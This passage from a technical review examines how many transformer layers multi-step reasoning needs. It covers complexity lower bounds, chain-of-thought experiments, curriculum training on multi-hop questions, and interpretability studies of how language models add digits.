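where the z's are the books, the i's are the pages and the w's are the lines. The prompt contains all the books as tables. It gives them in reverse order, starting with the last and largest, and the list of lines comes at the very end.

The theorem is that a transformer with L layers cannot solve this task for L functions in a prompt of n tokens if

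H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here d is the size of the vector that a single head handles, not the full width. The number of layers must also be small compared with the prompt, at most about log log n. A transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, and its head size and precision grow only as powers of log n. So for any fixed L, removing one layer means the network's size has to grow as a power of n.

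Of the results here, this comes closest to proving that k steps need k layers. A small network with L layers cannot do L steps, but one more layer is enough. Doubling fails because of the order of the prompt. The last book comes first, so its tokens cannot read anything that follows. Tokens of a book later in the prompt can read an earlier one, but to join the two they need to know which line to read. That information comes only at the end of the prompt, so they would have to prepare for every possible line.

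If attention ran in both directions, as in BERT, the early tokens could read the list of lines, and a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the left-to-right masking in models that generate text, and their proof depends on that masking. Proving a comparable limit for two-way models would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

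The proof treats the books and the list of lines as players in a row who exchange messages in rounds, one round per layer. After each round, Chen and colleagues keep a set of possible contents for the early books that have led to the same messages so far. The set shrinks with each round, but the early books contain so much more information than the later players can collect that it is still large after the last round. It then contains two versions of the last book that differ in an entry the question is about. The network gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

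The numbers in the theorem are even further from practice than those in the bound of Yao and colleagues. For heads like those in GPT-2 small, H × d × p is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288. With one layer, the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10^65 tokens. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256 and the prompt would need more than 10^1,046 tokens. For one layer and a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem requires H × d × p to be at most 2.4, which is too small for any useful network.

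Yao and colleagues also note that the result does not apply to their k-hop questions, where each relation takes only one argument, the current person, and there is no separate list at the end. A proof that plain k-hop questions need more layers as k grows would have to work without that list or restrict attention as they did.

### A claim about knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as points joined by labelled links, such as a link from a film to its director. In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) state a theorem about finding the points that can be reached by following k links. They say any transformer needs on the order of k layers to do this when k grows with the input, even if every position can read from every other.

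That cannot be right if the graph connectivity result in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* is correct. A k-hop question becomes a connectivity question if we make k + 1 copies of all the points and have each link lead from one copy to the next. The target is k links from the start exactly when a path runs from the start in the first copy to the target in the last. For 1,000 points and 500 hops, this gives a graph of 501,000 points, and the formula 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 gives 56 layers. The method needs an enormous number of blank tokens, but the theorem as stated does not exclude them.

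Petersen and colleagues use the same copies in their proof. They argue that connectivity lies outside TC0, so the number of layers must grow beyond any constant, and they conclude that it must grow in proportion to k. The last step does not follow, because log k also grows beyond any constant. The first step also depends on a conjecture. In their appendix, they describe connectivity as "not known to lie in" TC0, but in the proof they treat it as outside TC0.

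They also argue less formally that each layer can extend a point's reach by only one link. This is false for global attention, because a point can read directly from the furthest point it has reached and copy the information held there, so its reach can double with each layer. The argument is sound if a mask lets each point read only from its neighbours, which makes this jump impossible. Their theorem thus holds for masked attention but not for global attention, which it explicitly includes.

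Petersen and colleagues tested whether such a mask helps a network to learn. On three-hop questions about films, a three-layer transformer without the mask answered 12.9% correctly, compared with 85.4% for one with the mask but no information about link types. Both networks had three layers, so a lack of depth cannot explain the gap. They note that their theorem does not cover the one to three hops they tested, because circuits of constant depth can handle any fixed number of hops.

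### How written steps add depth

The limits above apply to a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude models that read their own earlier output. If a 12-layer network writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, its longest chain of computation can pass through about 12,000 layers.

For the A5 problem, the model can write down the order of the five objects after each rearrangement. To produce the next token, it finds the latest order and the next rearrangement in the list, then looks up their combination in a table. There are 60 possible orders and 60 possible rearrangements, so the table has 3,600 entries, and a few layers are enough for a list of any length. A list of 1,000 rearrangements takes 1,000 written tokens. Solving it in a single pass instead takes 45 layers, according to the formula for regular languages.

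In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) generalised this idea by proving that a transformer of constant depth that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Each token can record the output of one gate. Attention fetches the earlier tokens that serve as the gate's inputs, and the feed-forward part computes the result. Because the transformer computes the gates one at a time, the circuit's depth no longer matters. Any polynomial-time algorithm corresponds to circuits of polynomial size, so a transformer can run it by writing a polynomial number of tokens.

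*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared answering directly with writing out the derivation first on two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer of bounded depth can solve these tasks directly only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve both when it writes out the derivation.

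Both comparisons rely on the TC0 limit for the model that answers directly, so the advantage of written steps depends on a conjecture. Chen and colleagues proved an advantage without a conjecture for their own task. A single layer that writes L steps can compose the L functions with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, while L layers without written steps need a number that grows as a power of n.

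A model that writes out its steps must write more tokens as the task grows. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* proves that, for repeated function composition, the number of tokens must grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem size.

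## What small transformers learn at different depths

Training may not find weights that solve a task even when the network has enough layers for it. Three studies trained small transformers from scratch on tasks with several serial steps: recalling a chain of facts from memory, following links in the prompt, and combining rearrangements. In all three, networks with enough layers failed unless they had a lot of data or help with the intermediate steps.

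### Two, three and four hops from memory

Yao and colleagues invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They divided the people into five tiers of 100 and, for each relation, linked each person to a random person in the next tier up. They then trained a 12-layer network built like GPT-2 small on profiles that listed each person's facts and on questions that combined those facts. The test questions did not appear in the training data, so the network could not answer them by memorising answers.

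Every question started from one of the 100 people in the bottom tier and had 20 possible relations at each hop, so there were 100 × 20^k possible k-hop questions. The researchers raised the number of training questions in stages and counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%. Guessing within the right tier would score 1%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of all questions | Accuracy with the next smaller amount |
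|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 4.9% (100,000) |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 6.3% (1 million) |

Each extra hop took ten times as much data, which Yao and colleagues describe as exponential growth. The exact rate is uncertain because they had only three data points and tested widely spaced dataset sizes. They did not try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions, and the minimum for four hops could be anywhere between one and two million.

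On four-hop questions, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 100% when the training data grew from one million questions to two million. The network had 12 layers in both cases, so more data alone can cause a sudden jump in ability.

Extra layers did not make up for missing data either. On a smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, 80,000 training questions were enough for four hops. With 40,000, the 12-layer network got 9.2% right, a 24-layer network built like GPT-2 medium got 10.2%, and a 36-layer network built like GPT-2 large got 11.0%.

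The amount of training data needed seems to depend more on the number of possible combinations of relations than on the number of hops. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two places of a four-hop question, the number of combinations fell from 160,000 to 400. The network then learned the task from 20,000 questions, though it still had to make four hops. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar requirement for network size. Without written steps, its constructions need either token vectors whose length grows with the number of combinations or a very wide feed-forward part.

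To find out how the trained network answered four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to identify the people along the chain from its internal vectors. Only the last token before the answer held information about all four people. The researchers then replaced the vector at that token, one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that differed in one of these people, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first person had the most effect in layer 1 and little effect after that. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in later layers still. The network had therefore learned to look up one person after another, at roughly one hop per layer, and it started to read the fourth relation only at about layer 4.

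### How many layers the hops took

The finding that the number of layers must grow "linearly in k" rests partly on the theorem about Alice and Bob, which is too weak to matter for networks of this size. The direct evidence is a small appendix experiment that Yao and colleagues call preliminary. They trained networks with two to five layers on the smaller dataset, using amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers. The table gives each network's accuracy.

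| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Two to four hops is too short a range to show whether the required depth grows linearly or logarithmically with the number of hops. With the 90% pass mark used in the appendix, two, three and four hops take 3, 4 and 5 layers, which is a linear increase. With the 80% mark used elsewhere in the paper, they take 3, 4 and 4 layers. The doubling method needs the same depths for links in a prompt, if we allow one more layer when the number of hops is not a power of two. This doesn't mean that the networks used doubling, which would be inefficient for facts stored in the weights.

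The table also shows no sharp threshold. Guessing would score 2% on this dataset, but the three-layer network got 38% of four-hop questions right and the two-layer network got 25%. The two-layer network did better on four hops than on three, perhaps because it had four times as many training questions for four hops. More data might have helped the shallow networks pass too, so their failures do not show that they had too few layers. The experiment supports the weaker claim that deeper networks learn longer chains more easily from a given amount of data.

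### Following links in the prompt

Mușat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains whose links all appear in the prompt. In the string "CD … BC … AB … A", for example, three steps lead from the final A to D. He calls this the retrieval problem and shows, under two simplifying assumptions, that D steps need at least

log₃(2D)

layers. As in the tripling limit, a position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and it then receives everything stored there.

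In the proof, the relevant positions form a line in which neighbours share one piece of information. The final A shares a letter with the A in "AB", that A shares a location code with the B beside it, and that B shares a letter with the B in "BC". The last position has to collect 2D + 1 consecutive pieces to reach the answer. Each position starts with at most two pieces. Each layer can merge a position's stretch of pieces with one stretch from each side, so after t layers the position holds at most 3^t + 1 pieces. This is enough only if 3^t is at least 2D.

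The bound is loose even under its own assumptions, because it gives one layer for a single step and an induction head needs two. The final token sits at one end of the line, so its stretch can grow in only one direction. Accounting for this raises the bound to log₃(4D + 1), which gives two layers for a single step. Like the tripling limit, the bound covers only networks that find links by matching, but a real attention head can also average over positions it shares nothing with.

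Mușat trained three 12-layer networks, with one attention head per layer, on three-step chains and found that each used four heads, although three would have been enough. He identified the useful heads from the networks' attention patterns. To check the result, he replaced the attention in each useful layer with a hand-made pattern that attended only to the expected position, and disabled the attention in the other layers. The error stayed low. In one network, the useful heads were in layers 5, 7, 11 and 12. All three networks began by joining the two letters of each pair, but they combined the links in different ways.

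Training does little to push a network towards the shortest method when it has layers to spare, so we cannot work out a task's minimum depth by counting the layers a trained network uses.

Mușat also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, four large language models from 2024. Each prompt mixed several chains of equations such as "b = a", so the model could not just pick the only number in the prompt. It had to state the value of a variable without writing anything else. Guessing would score 25%. The models were almost perfect on chains of up to five equations, and GPT-4o also did well on five-step puzzles about people and places.

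These results show that large models can follow several links in one pass, but they are weak evidence about the effect of depth. The longest chains in the test had 13 steps. Mușat's bound for that length is three layers, and the one-link-per-layer method takes 14, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. A lack of layers is therefore unlikely to explain mistakes that such a model makes on 13 steps.

### The ceiling of a task

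The TC0 limit implies that a network with a fixed number of layers must get some lists of rearrangements wrong once the lists are long enough, but it could still be right on 99.9% of them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Ceiling of a Task* how accurate such a network can be on average. They define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any shallow circuit reaches on inputs drawn from a given distribution. A shallow circuit here is one whose depth stays below a constant d and whose size stays below a fixed power of the input length n.

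The definition has to fix the depth and the power first. Otherwise, a large enough circuit could store all the answers for any single length, and the ceiling would always be 100%. As with the TC0 limit, the input length at which a ceiling takes effect is unknown.

For random lists from A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is 1/60, which is no better than guessing. This depends on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1. A circuit that beat guessing on random lists could be used to solve every list, which the conjecture rules out. A list can be disguised by inserting a random rearrangement and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, and another random rearrangement at each end, then merging each item with the insertions on either side of it. The new list is random, but its result differs from the original only by the two known rearrangements at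 the ends. A circuit could process many disguised copies in parallel and work out the right answer from the pattern of its guesses.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about models that write a chain of thought. All three proofs use the fact that a fixed number of sequential forward passes still amounts to a shallow circuit.

The first, called Necessity, is that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling once the chain it wrote is replaced with something that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The model may have run for thousands of passes, but only the last one affects the answer.

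The second theorem, Depth, is about imitating the chain. If a shallow circuit writes chains that differ from the model's own by an average distance η, then

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η.

The distance is 0 when the two produce the same chains equally often and 1 when they have no chains in common. If a model solves 90% of long A5 lists, any shallow imitation of it is at a distance of at least about 0.88. So no fixed number of passes can produce an accurate model's chains, even approximately.

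According to the third theorem, Locality, a shallow circuit must be able to read the answer from the question and the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model itself needs only one more pass to answer.

### Word problems with two, four and eight layers

To test these limits, He and colleagues trained transformers of width 512 on lists from four groups. One set of networks had to answer in a single pass. During training, these networks received the correct running result at every position, which gave them much more guidance than the final answer alone. The table shows the accuracy of four-layer networks on lists of 128 items, next to the accuracy of guessing and the ceiling.

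| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | Accuracy in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5: even rearrangements of five objects | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| S5: all rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A4 × Z5: even rearrangements of four objects, plus addition modulo 5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Z60: addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling for S5 is twice the guessing rate because a shallow circuit can count the odd rearrangements in the list. That count determines whether the result is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 answers.

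On A4 × Z5, the networks fell far short of perfect accuracy, a failure the proofs do not predict. A shallow circuit can solve this task completely, since rearrangements of four objects are one of the easy cases. But the networks learned only the part of the result that does not depend on the order of the list, which narrows the answer to four candidates. They identified the right four almost every time, but guessed among them and so gave the right answer a quarter of the time.

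Depth had a large effect on A5. The researchers measured how far into a list a network could go before its accuracy on the running result fell below 90%.

| Layers | Rearrangements tracked | Rearrangements per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 7.5 |
| 8 | about 110 | 14 |

Accuracy on the final answer dropped sharply at matching points. Two-layer networks failed on lists of 16 and four-layer networks failed on lists of 64, while eight-layer networks still answered correctly 88.6% of the time on lists of 64.

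A network with two layers can thus carry out about eight steps, which contradicts the claim that k steps need k layers. A network with eight layers can carry out about 14 times as many, so the number of steps grows faster than proportionally with depth but slower than exponentially. Going from two to four layers nearly quadrupled the number of steps. If growth were exponential, four more layers would have nearly quadrupled it twice more, but they multiplied it by less than four. However, the lists in this comparison had at most 128 items, so the figure for eight layers may be too low.

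The number of steps per layer also depends on how researchers train and test the network. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on the same task, also at width 512, the fitted line gives a length of about 31 for eight layers, compared with 110 here. They required higher accuracy and trained on longer lists. A formula fitted to one set of training runs will not reliably predict the threshold in another.

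### What happens when the chain of thought disappears

Networks that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved A5 lists of every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced these results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers also relied on their chains of thought, solving 71% to 80% of lists with them and under 2% without them.

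These results agree with the Necessity theorem, but the networks also fell to guessing on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100% and the theorem does not require a drop. A network that has learned to copy its answer from a chain may have no other way of finding it, even if the task is easy enough for a single pass. A drop after erasing the chain therefore shows that a model relied on it, but does not show that every model of that depth needs one.

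Shorter chains gave a similarly puzzling result. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only every second running result, every fourth, and so on, and none did better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain must grow with the input, but a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input. In that chain, each step only has to combine two more rearrangements with the last result, and four-layer networks in the other experiment tracked about 30. The depth was clearly sufficient, so the failure must come from training.

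The researchers then put the rearrangement task into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object that turns from one named orientation to another and included tables showing where each rotation leads. With up to 2,048 tokens for its chain, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of lists of four rotations and 29% of lists of eight. With filler in place of the chain, it solved about 1% of each. It did about as well on four-item lists for addition modulo 60, which used the same kind of tables, solving 60% with the chain and 1% without it.

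He and colleagues had expected almost no drop on addition and on A4 × Z5, but report that they were wrong. A shortage of layers cannot explain the result, because the list has only four items and the model has 64 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for regular languages implies that 13 layers are enough.

They also erased chains on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much accuracy fell when filler replaced the chain and the model had to answer immediately.

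| Problems | Models | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | All four | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 0.82 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 0.69 |

On MATH-500, the models still solved 13% to 33% of problems without their chains, and the largest model solved the most. He and colleagues treat this remaining accuracy as the part that needs no serial computation. But nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, and the results on addition show that models may fail without a chain for reasons other than a need for serial computation. The remaining accuracy is better read as what these particular models could do in one pass when the researchers suddenly removed their chains.

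Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, probably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared in at least a third of the shuffled chains. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy tracked how often that part already contained the answer. With the first half of the chain, Qwen3-32B scored 33% on AIME 2024, and that half contained the answer for 38% of the problems, so the model could hardly ever finish the second half of the work in a single pass.

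### Learning one step at a time

In all three studies, networks learned much more easily when training included the intermediate steps. Mușat's experiment shows this most directly. He trained networks on prompts with four interleaved chains and gave the symbols new random vectors in every prompt, so memorising facts didn't help. In one version, the network had to output only the last symbol of each chain. In the other, it had to output every symbol along the way, which he calls an implicit curriculum because the early symbols are easier to find. He trained 64 networks for each version, eight at each depth from one to eight layers.

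When the target was only the last symbol, all 64 networks failed on three-step chains. Their error stayed above 0.7, while always answering with the average value would give an error of about 1. Four layers are enough for three steps even at one link per layer, so the deeper networks had more than they needed. When the target was the whole chain, training succeeded even on five-step chains, although later symbols were harder to learn and took more layers.

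The order of learning suggests why this helped. In every run with the whole chain as the target, the error fell first for the first symbol, then for each later symbol in turn. Mușat tracked this in a 24-layer network that learned four-step chains. The network made little progress for the first 450 of 800 passes through the training data. Then an induction head appeared abruptly across layers 14 and 21 and found the first symbol. A head in layer 22 soon used its result to find the second, and heads in layers 23 and 24 later did the same for the third and fourth. If the network had been trained only on the last symbol, the first of these heads would not have reduced the error until all the others were in place.

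A curriculum is not always necessary. With two million training questions, the networks of Yao and colleagues learned to answer four-hop questions from the final answers alone. Without a curriculum, the parts of the network that looked up the first three people appeared at about the same time, around training step 17,000, instead of one after another.

A curriculum greatly reduced the data needed, however. Yao and colleagues trained the network first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop questions. It then reached 100% accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was about a ninth of the original amount. At each stage, the network added the lookup for one more person to those it already had.

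The order of the questions mattered as well as their content. When the researchers mixed the same easier questions with the hard ones from the start, learning four-hop questions still took two million hard questions on the larger dataset. On the smaller dataset, mixing halved the number of hard questions needed. Even with the curriculum, the data needed grew with the number of hops, from 40,000 three-hop questions for three hops to 100,000 four-hop questions for four.

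The running results played the same role in He and colleagues' experiments. Networks that received only the final answer during training learned nothing on any of the four groups. They could not even add eight numbers modulo 60, although networks of the same size could when they received the running totals. On S5, the researchers also trained networks to predict only whether the result was odd or even, which a shallow circuit can determine by counting. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the final answer was the only target, and longer training on the full task, up to 120,000 steps, did not help the networks learn this distinction.

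Later work has used the hop-by-hop curriculum in other kinds of model. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) applies it to looped models, which gain depth without extra parameters by running the same layers several times. Training moves to the next number of hops only when the model gets 95% of new questions right, and stops when the model can no longer reach 95%. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tests a curriculum on language models already trained on ordinary text. These models did better on 11 benchmarks than models given the same amount of training without a curriculum. The largest gains were on long deductions, where a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by 14.3 percentage points without any added layers.

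## How language models do arithmetic digit by digit

Addition is one of the few multi-step tasks that researchers have traced in detail inside released language models. These models process the digits separately, but all in the same layers. The method taught in school instead goes from right to left and finishes each column before starting the next, because a column may pass on a carry. A model that followed this method at one column per layer would produce the units digit in one layer, the tens digit in the next and the hundreds digit in the one after.

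The most direct evidence comes from *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B.

### Finding the neurons for each digit

The first matrix in the feed-forward part of a layer produces a long list of numbers, and each entry is a neuron. To find the neurons that respond to one column of a sum, Baeumel and colleagues gave the models 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, none of which involved a carry. They grouped the sums by the pair of digits in that column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column.

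A neuron's Fisher score for a column compares how much its activation differs between these groups with how much it varies within them:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here c runs over the digit pairs, n_c is the number of sums with that pair, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and μ is its mean over all sums. A neuron that responds only to the units digits gets a high score for the units column and low scores for the other two.

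Fifty-five pairs of units digits produce no carry. With 1,000 sums, an unrelated neuron would score about 0.06 by chance. The neurons that score above a cut-off form the digit-position circuit for that column. The researchers tried cut-offs from 0.4 to 1.0 and report the one that worked best for each column, so their results show the method at its best.

The search covered only the layers in which the answer could be forming. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, attention brings the two numbers to the last token before the answer at about layers 15 and 16, so the search started there and ended at layer 24. Including layers up to 28 made no significant difference.

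### Swapping one digit between two sums

A high score shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with certain digits. To test whether a circuit determines its digit of the answer, the researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced the circuit's activations with those from another sum. In their example, the model is given 347 + 231 = 578, but the activations of its units circuit are replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answers 573, which has the units digit of the second sum and the other two digits of the first.

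They repeated such swaps on 200 pairs of sums. For addition, the table shows how many percentage points the swaps added to the probability of the intended mixed answer. In brackets is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changed to the intended one.

| Circuit swapped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | +30.9 (51%) | +23.2 (24%) | +27.8 (44%) |
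| Tens | +22.8 (33%) | +17.7 (15%) | +42.6 (54%) |
| Hundreds | +45.6 (68.5%) | +29.7 (33.5%) | +37.4 (51.5%) |

Most other mixtures of the two sums' digits gained little probability, so a swap mainly affected the column it was aimed at. In one of the exceptions, swapping OLMo's units circuit also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with only the hundreds digit changed.

The swaps also shifted some probability to outputs that were not mixtures of the two sums' digits. Swapping the units circuit in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points but raised the combined probability of the seven other mixtures by only 49. The remaining 30 points went to outputs that were not mixtures.

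In Llama 3 70B, the same swap took only 37 points from the original answer, and the model often still gave that answer. The larger model may use more neurons for the computation than the circuit includes, or it may compute the same digit in several ways. Its flip rates for subtraction were even lower, at 20.5%, 7.5% and 10.5%.

In Llama 3 8B, the three circuits together include about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer, far more than the word "circuit" usually suggests. Addition and subtraction rely on mostly different neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer for each operation, the overlap was 9% to 20%, depending on the column. Baeumel and colleagues did not test multiplication or the role of attention heads.

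The results are most informative for models that represent a three-digit number as a single token, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The token for 347 doesn't show that the number is made up of a 3, a 4 and a 7. These models also write the answer as one token, so they have to produce all three digits in a single forward pass. They must therefore have learned their separate circuits for each digit in training.

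Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, reads and writes one digit per token. It can compute the later digits in later forward passes, so a separate circuit for the hundreds digit might only reflect how the text is split into tokens. Just before Gemma wrote the hundreds digit, the hundreds circuit took up 70% to 90% of the neurons per layer from layer 28 onwards. There was a large tens circuit only in layers 28 to 31, and no units circuit.

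### Circles, rules of thumb and rough estimates

Other studies of arithmetic in language models seem to offer competing accounts. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B tends to get single digits wrong instead of narrowly missing the total. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, it is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834.

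They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the models' internal vectors. Each probe looked for a digit t as a point on a circle,

(cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10),

so that 9 lies next to 0. On numbers that the probes had not seen in training, they got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe for the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

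Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these circles by moving one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit. The model then produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half the results were close. The circles affect the output, but the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, are enough for Llama 3 8B to solve simple problems with any of the four basic operations. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule of thumb. One neuron, for example, activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to even numbers. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score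 of 158 a little, and together they make it the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use an algorithm to add. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, the vector for a number follows a kind of helix, in which one component grows linearly with the number and four others go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

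Adding two numbers then works like turning the hands of several clocks. If the two numbers are at angles α and β on one of the circles, the model can find the position of their sum from identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For 47 + 36, the hand on the period-10 clock moves to 7, then advances six tenths of a turn and stops at 3. The hand on the period-100 clock stops at 83, which includes the carry, but neighbouring numbers on this clock are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 clock.

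*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel pathways in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the size of the result, and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the second pathway responds to the endings 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the first pathway puts the total in the nineties, only 95 fits both.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The period-10 clock is the same circle on which Levy and Geva read the units digit. For two-digit numbers, the period-100 clock gives the rough size and the period-10 clock gives the last digit, much like the two pathways in Claude. A neuron that responds to even results corresponds to the period-2 clock, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 gives a rough estimate of size.

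Baeumel and colleagues also found rules of thumb inside the circuits they identified. A neuron that responded to even results belonged to the units circuit, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. This evidence is only suggestive because they inspected a small number of neurons by eye.

The figures of 1.5% and 60% are compatible too, because they measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that can still produce the right answer when all the others stay at their average activation. Baeumel and colleagues counted every neuron whose activity depends clearly enough on the digits, whether or not the model needs it.

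Researchers disagree about whether these parts amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, which a true algorithm would not. But clocks with slightly inaccurate hands would also make mistakes, so errors alone don't show whether the model uses an algorithm. The helix also explains some other operations less well than addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it did better than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size on addition, but worse on multiplication by 1.5.

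*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own, that together point to one answer. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified account of arithmetic in language models is still an open problem.

### Three digits in the same ten layers

None of these accounts describes a separate layer for each digit. In Llama 3 8B, the circuits for units, tens and hundreds all lie in layers 15 to 24. "Digit by digit" refers to how the model divides the work among its neurons, not to the order in which it produces the digits.

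GPT-J does the computation in stages, but each stage handles all the clocks together. Attention brings the two numbers to the last token, mainly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an output token.

Baeumel and colleagues swapped activations in all ten layers at once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether one digit is ready slightly before another. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports measurements for each layer of an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Probes could hardly read the sum in the first eight layers, improved sharply around layer 16, and were almost always right from layer 19. Probes for carries in the units, tens and hundreds columns all began to improve at about layer 14 and were also close to 100% accuracy by layer 19.

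This is weaker evidence about long chains of carries. In random sums, whether the tens column produces a carry depends on the units column only when the tens digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A delay in those cases would hardly affect the average.

Very shallow networks can also work on digits in parallel. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer that adds multi-digit numbers in separate streams, one for each digit. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, uses layers 39 to 56 for the same three-digit sums that Llama 3 8B handles in ten layers. The number of layers a model uses for a sum is therefore a poor indication of how many the sum requires, as Mușat's small networks also showed.

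### How to settle every carry at once

Carries are the serial part of addition. Without them, a network could add all the columns independently in a single step, but carrying means that a small change at one end of a number can affect every digit of the result. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, give an extreme example in binary. The sums 1 + 126 and 1 + 127 differ in one bit of the input, but their results, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in all eight bits.

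In 457 + 543, the units digits add up to 10, which carries 1 to the tens column. The tens digits add up to 9, so the carry makes 10 and produces another carry to the hundreds column. The same happens there, giving 1,000. The school method takes three steps in order here, and could take 50 for two 50-digit numbers.

Hardware designers avoid this wait by giving each column two signals. A column *generates* a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, whatever arrives from the right. It *propagates* a carry if its digits add up to exactly 9, passing one on only if it receives one. A column that adds up to 8 or less stops any carry.

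| Column | Digits | Sum | Generates | Propagates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (0) | 7 + 3 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tens (1) | 5 + 4 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Hundreds (2) | 4 + 5 | 9 | No | Yes |

If g stands for "generates" and p for "propagates", the carries into the tens, hundreds and thousands columns are

c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ or (p₁ and g₀)

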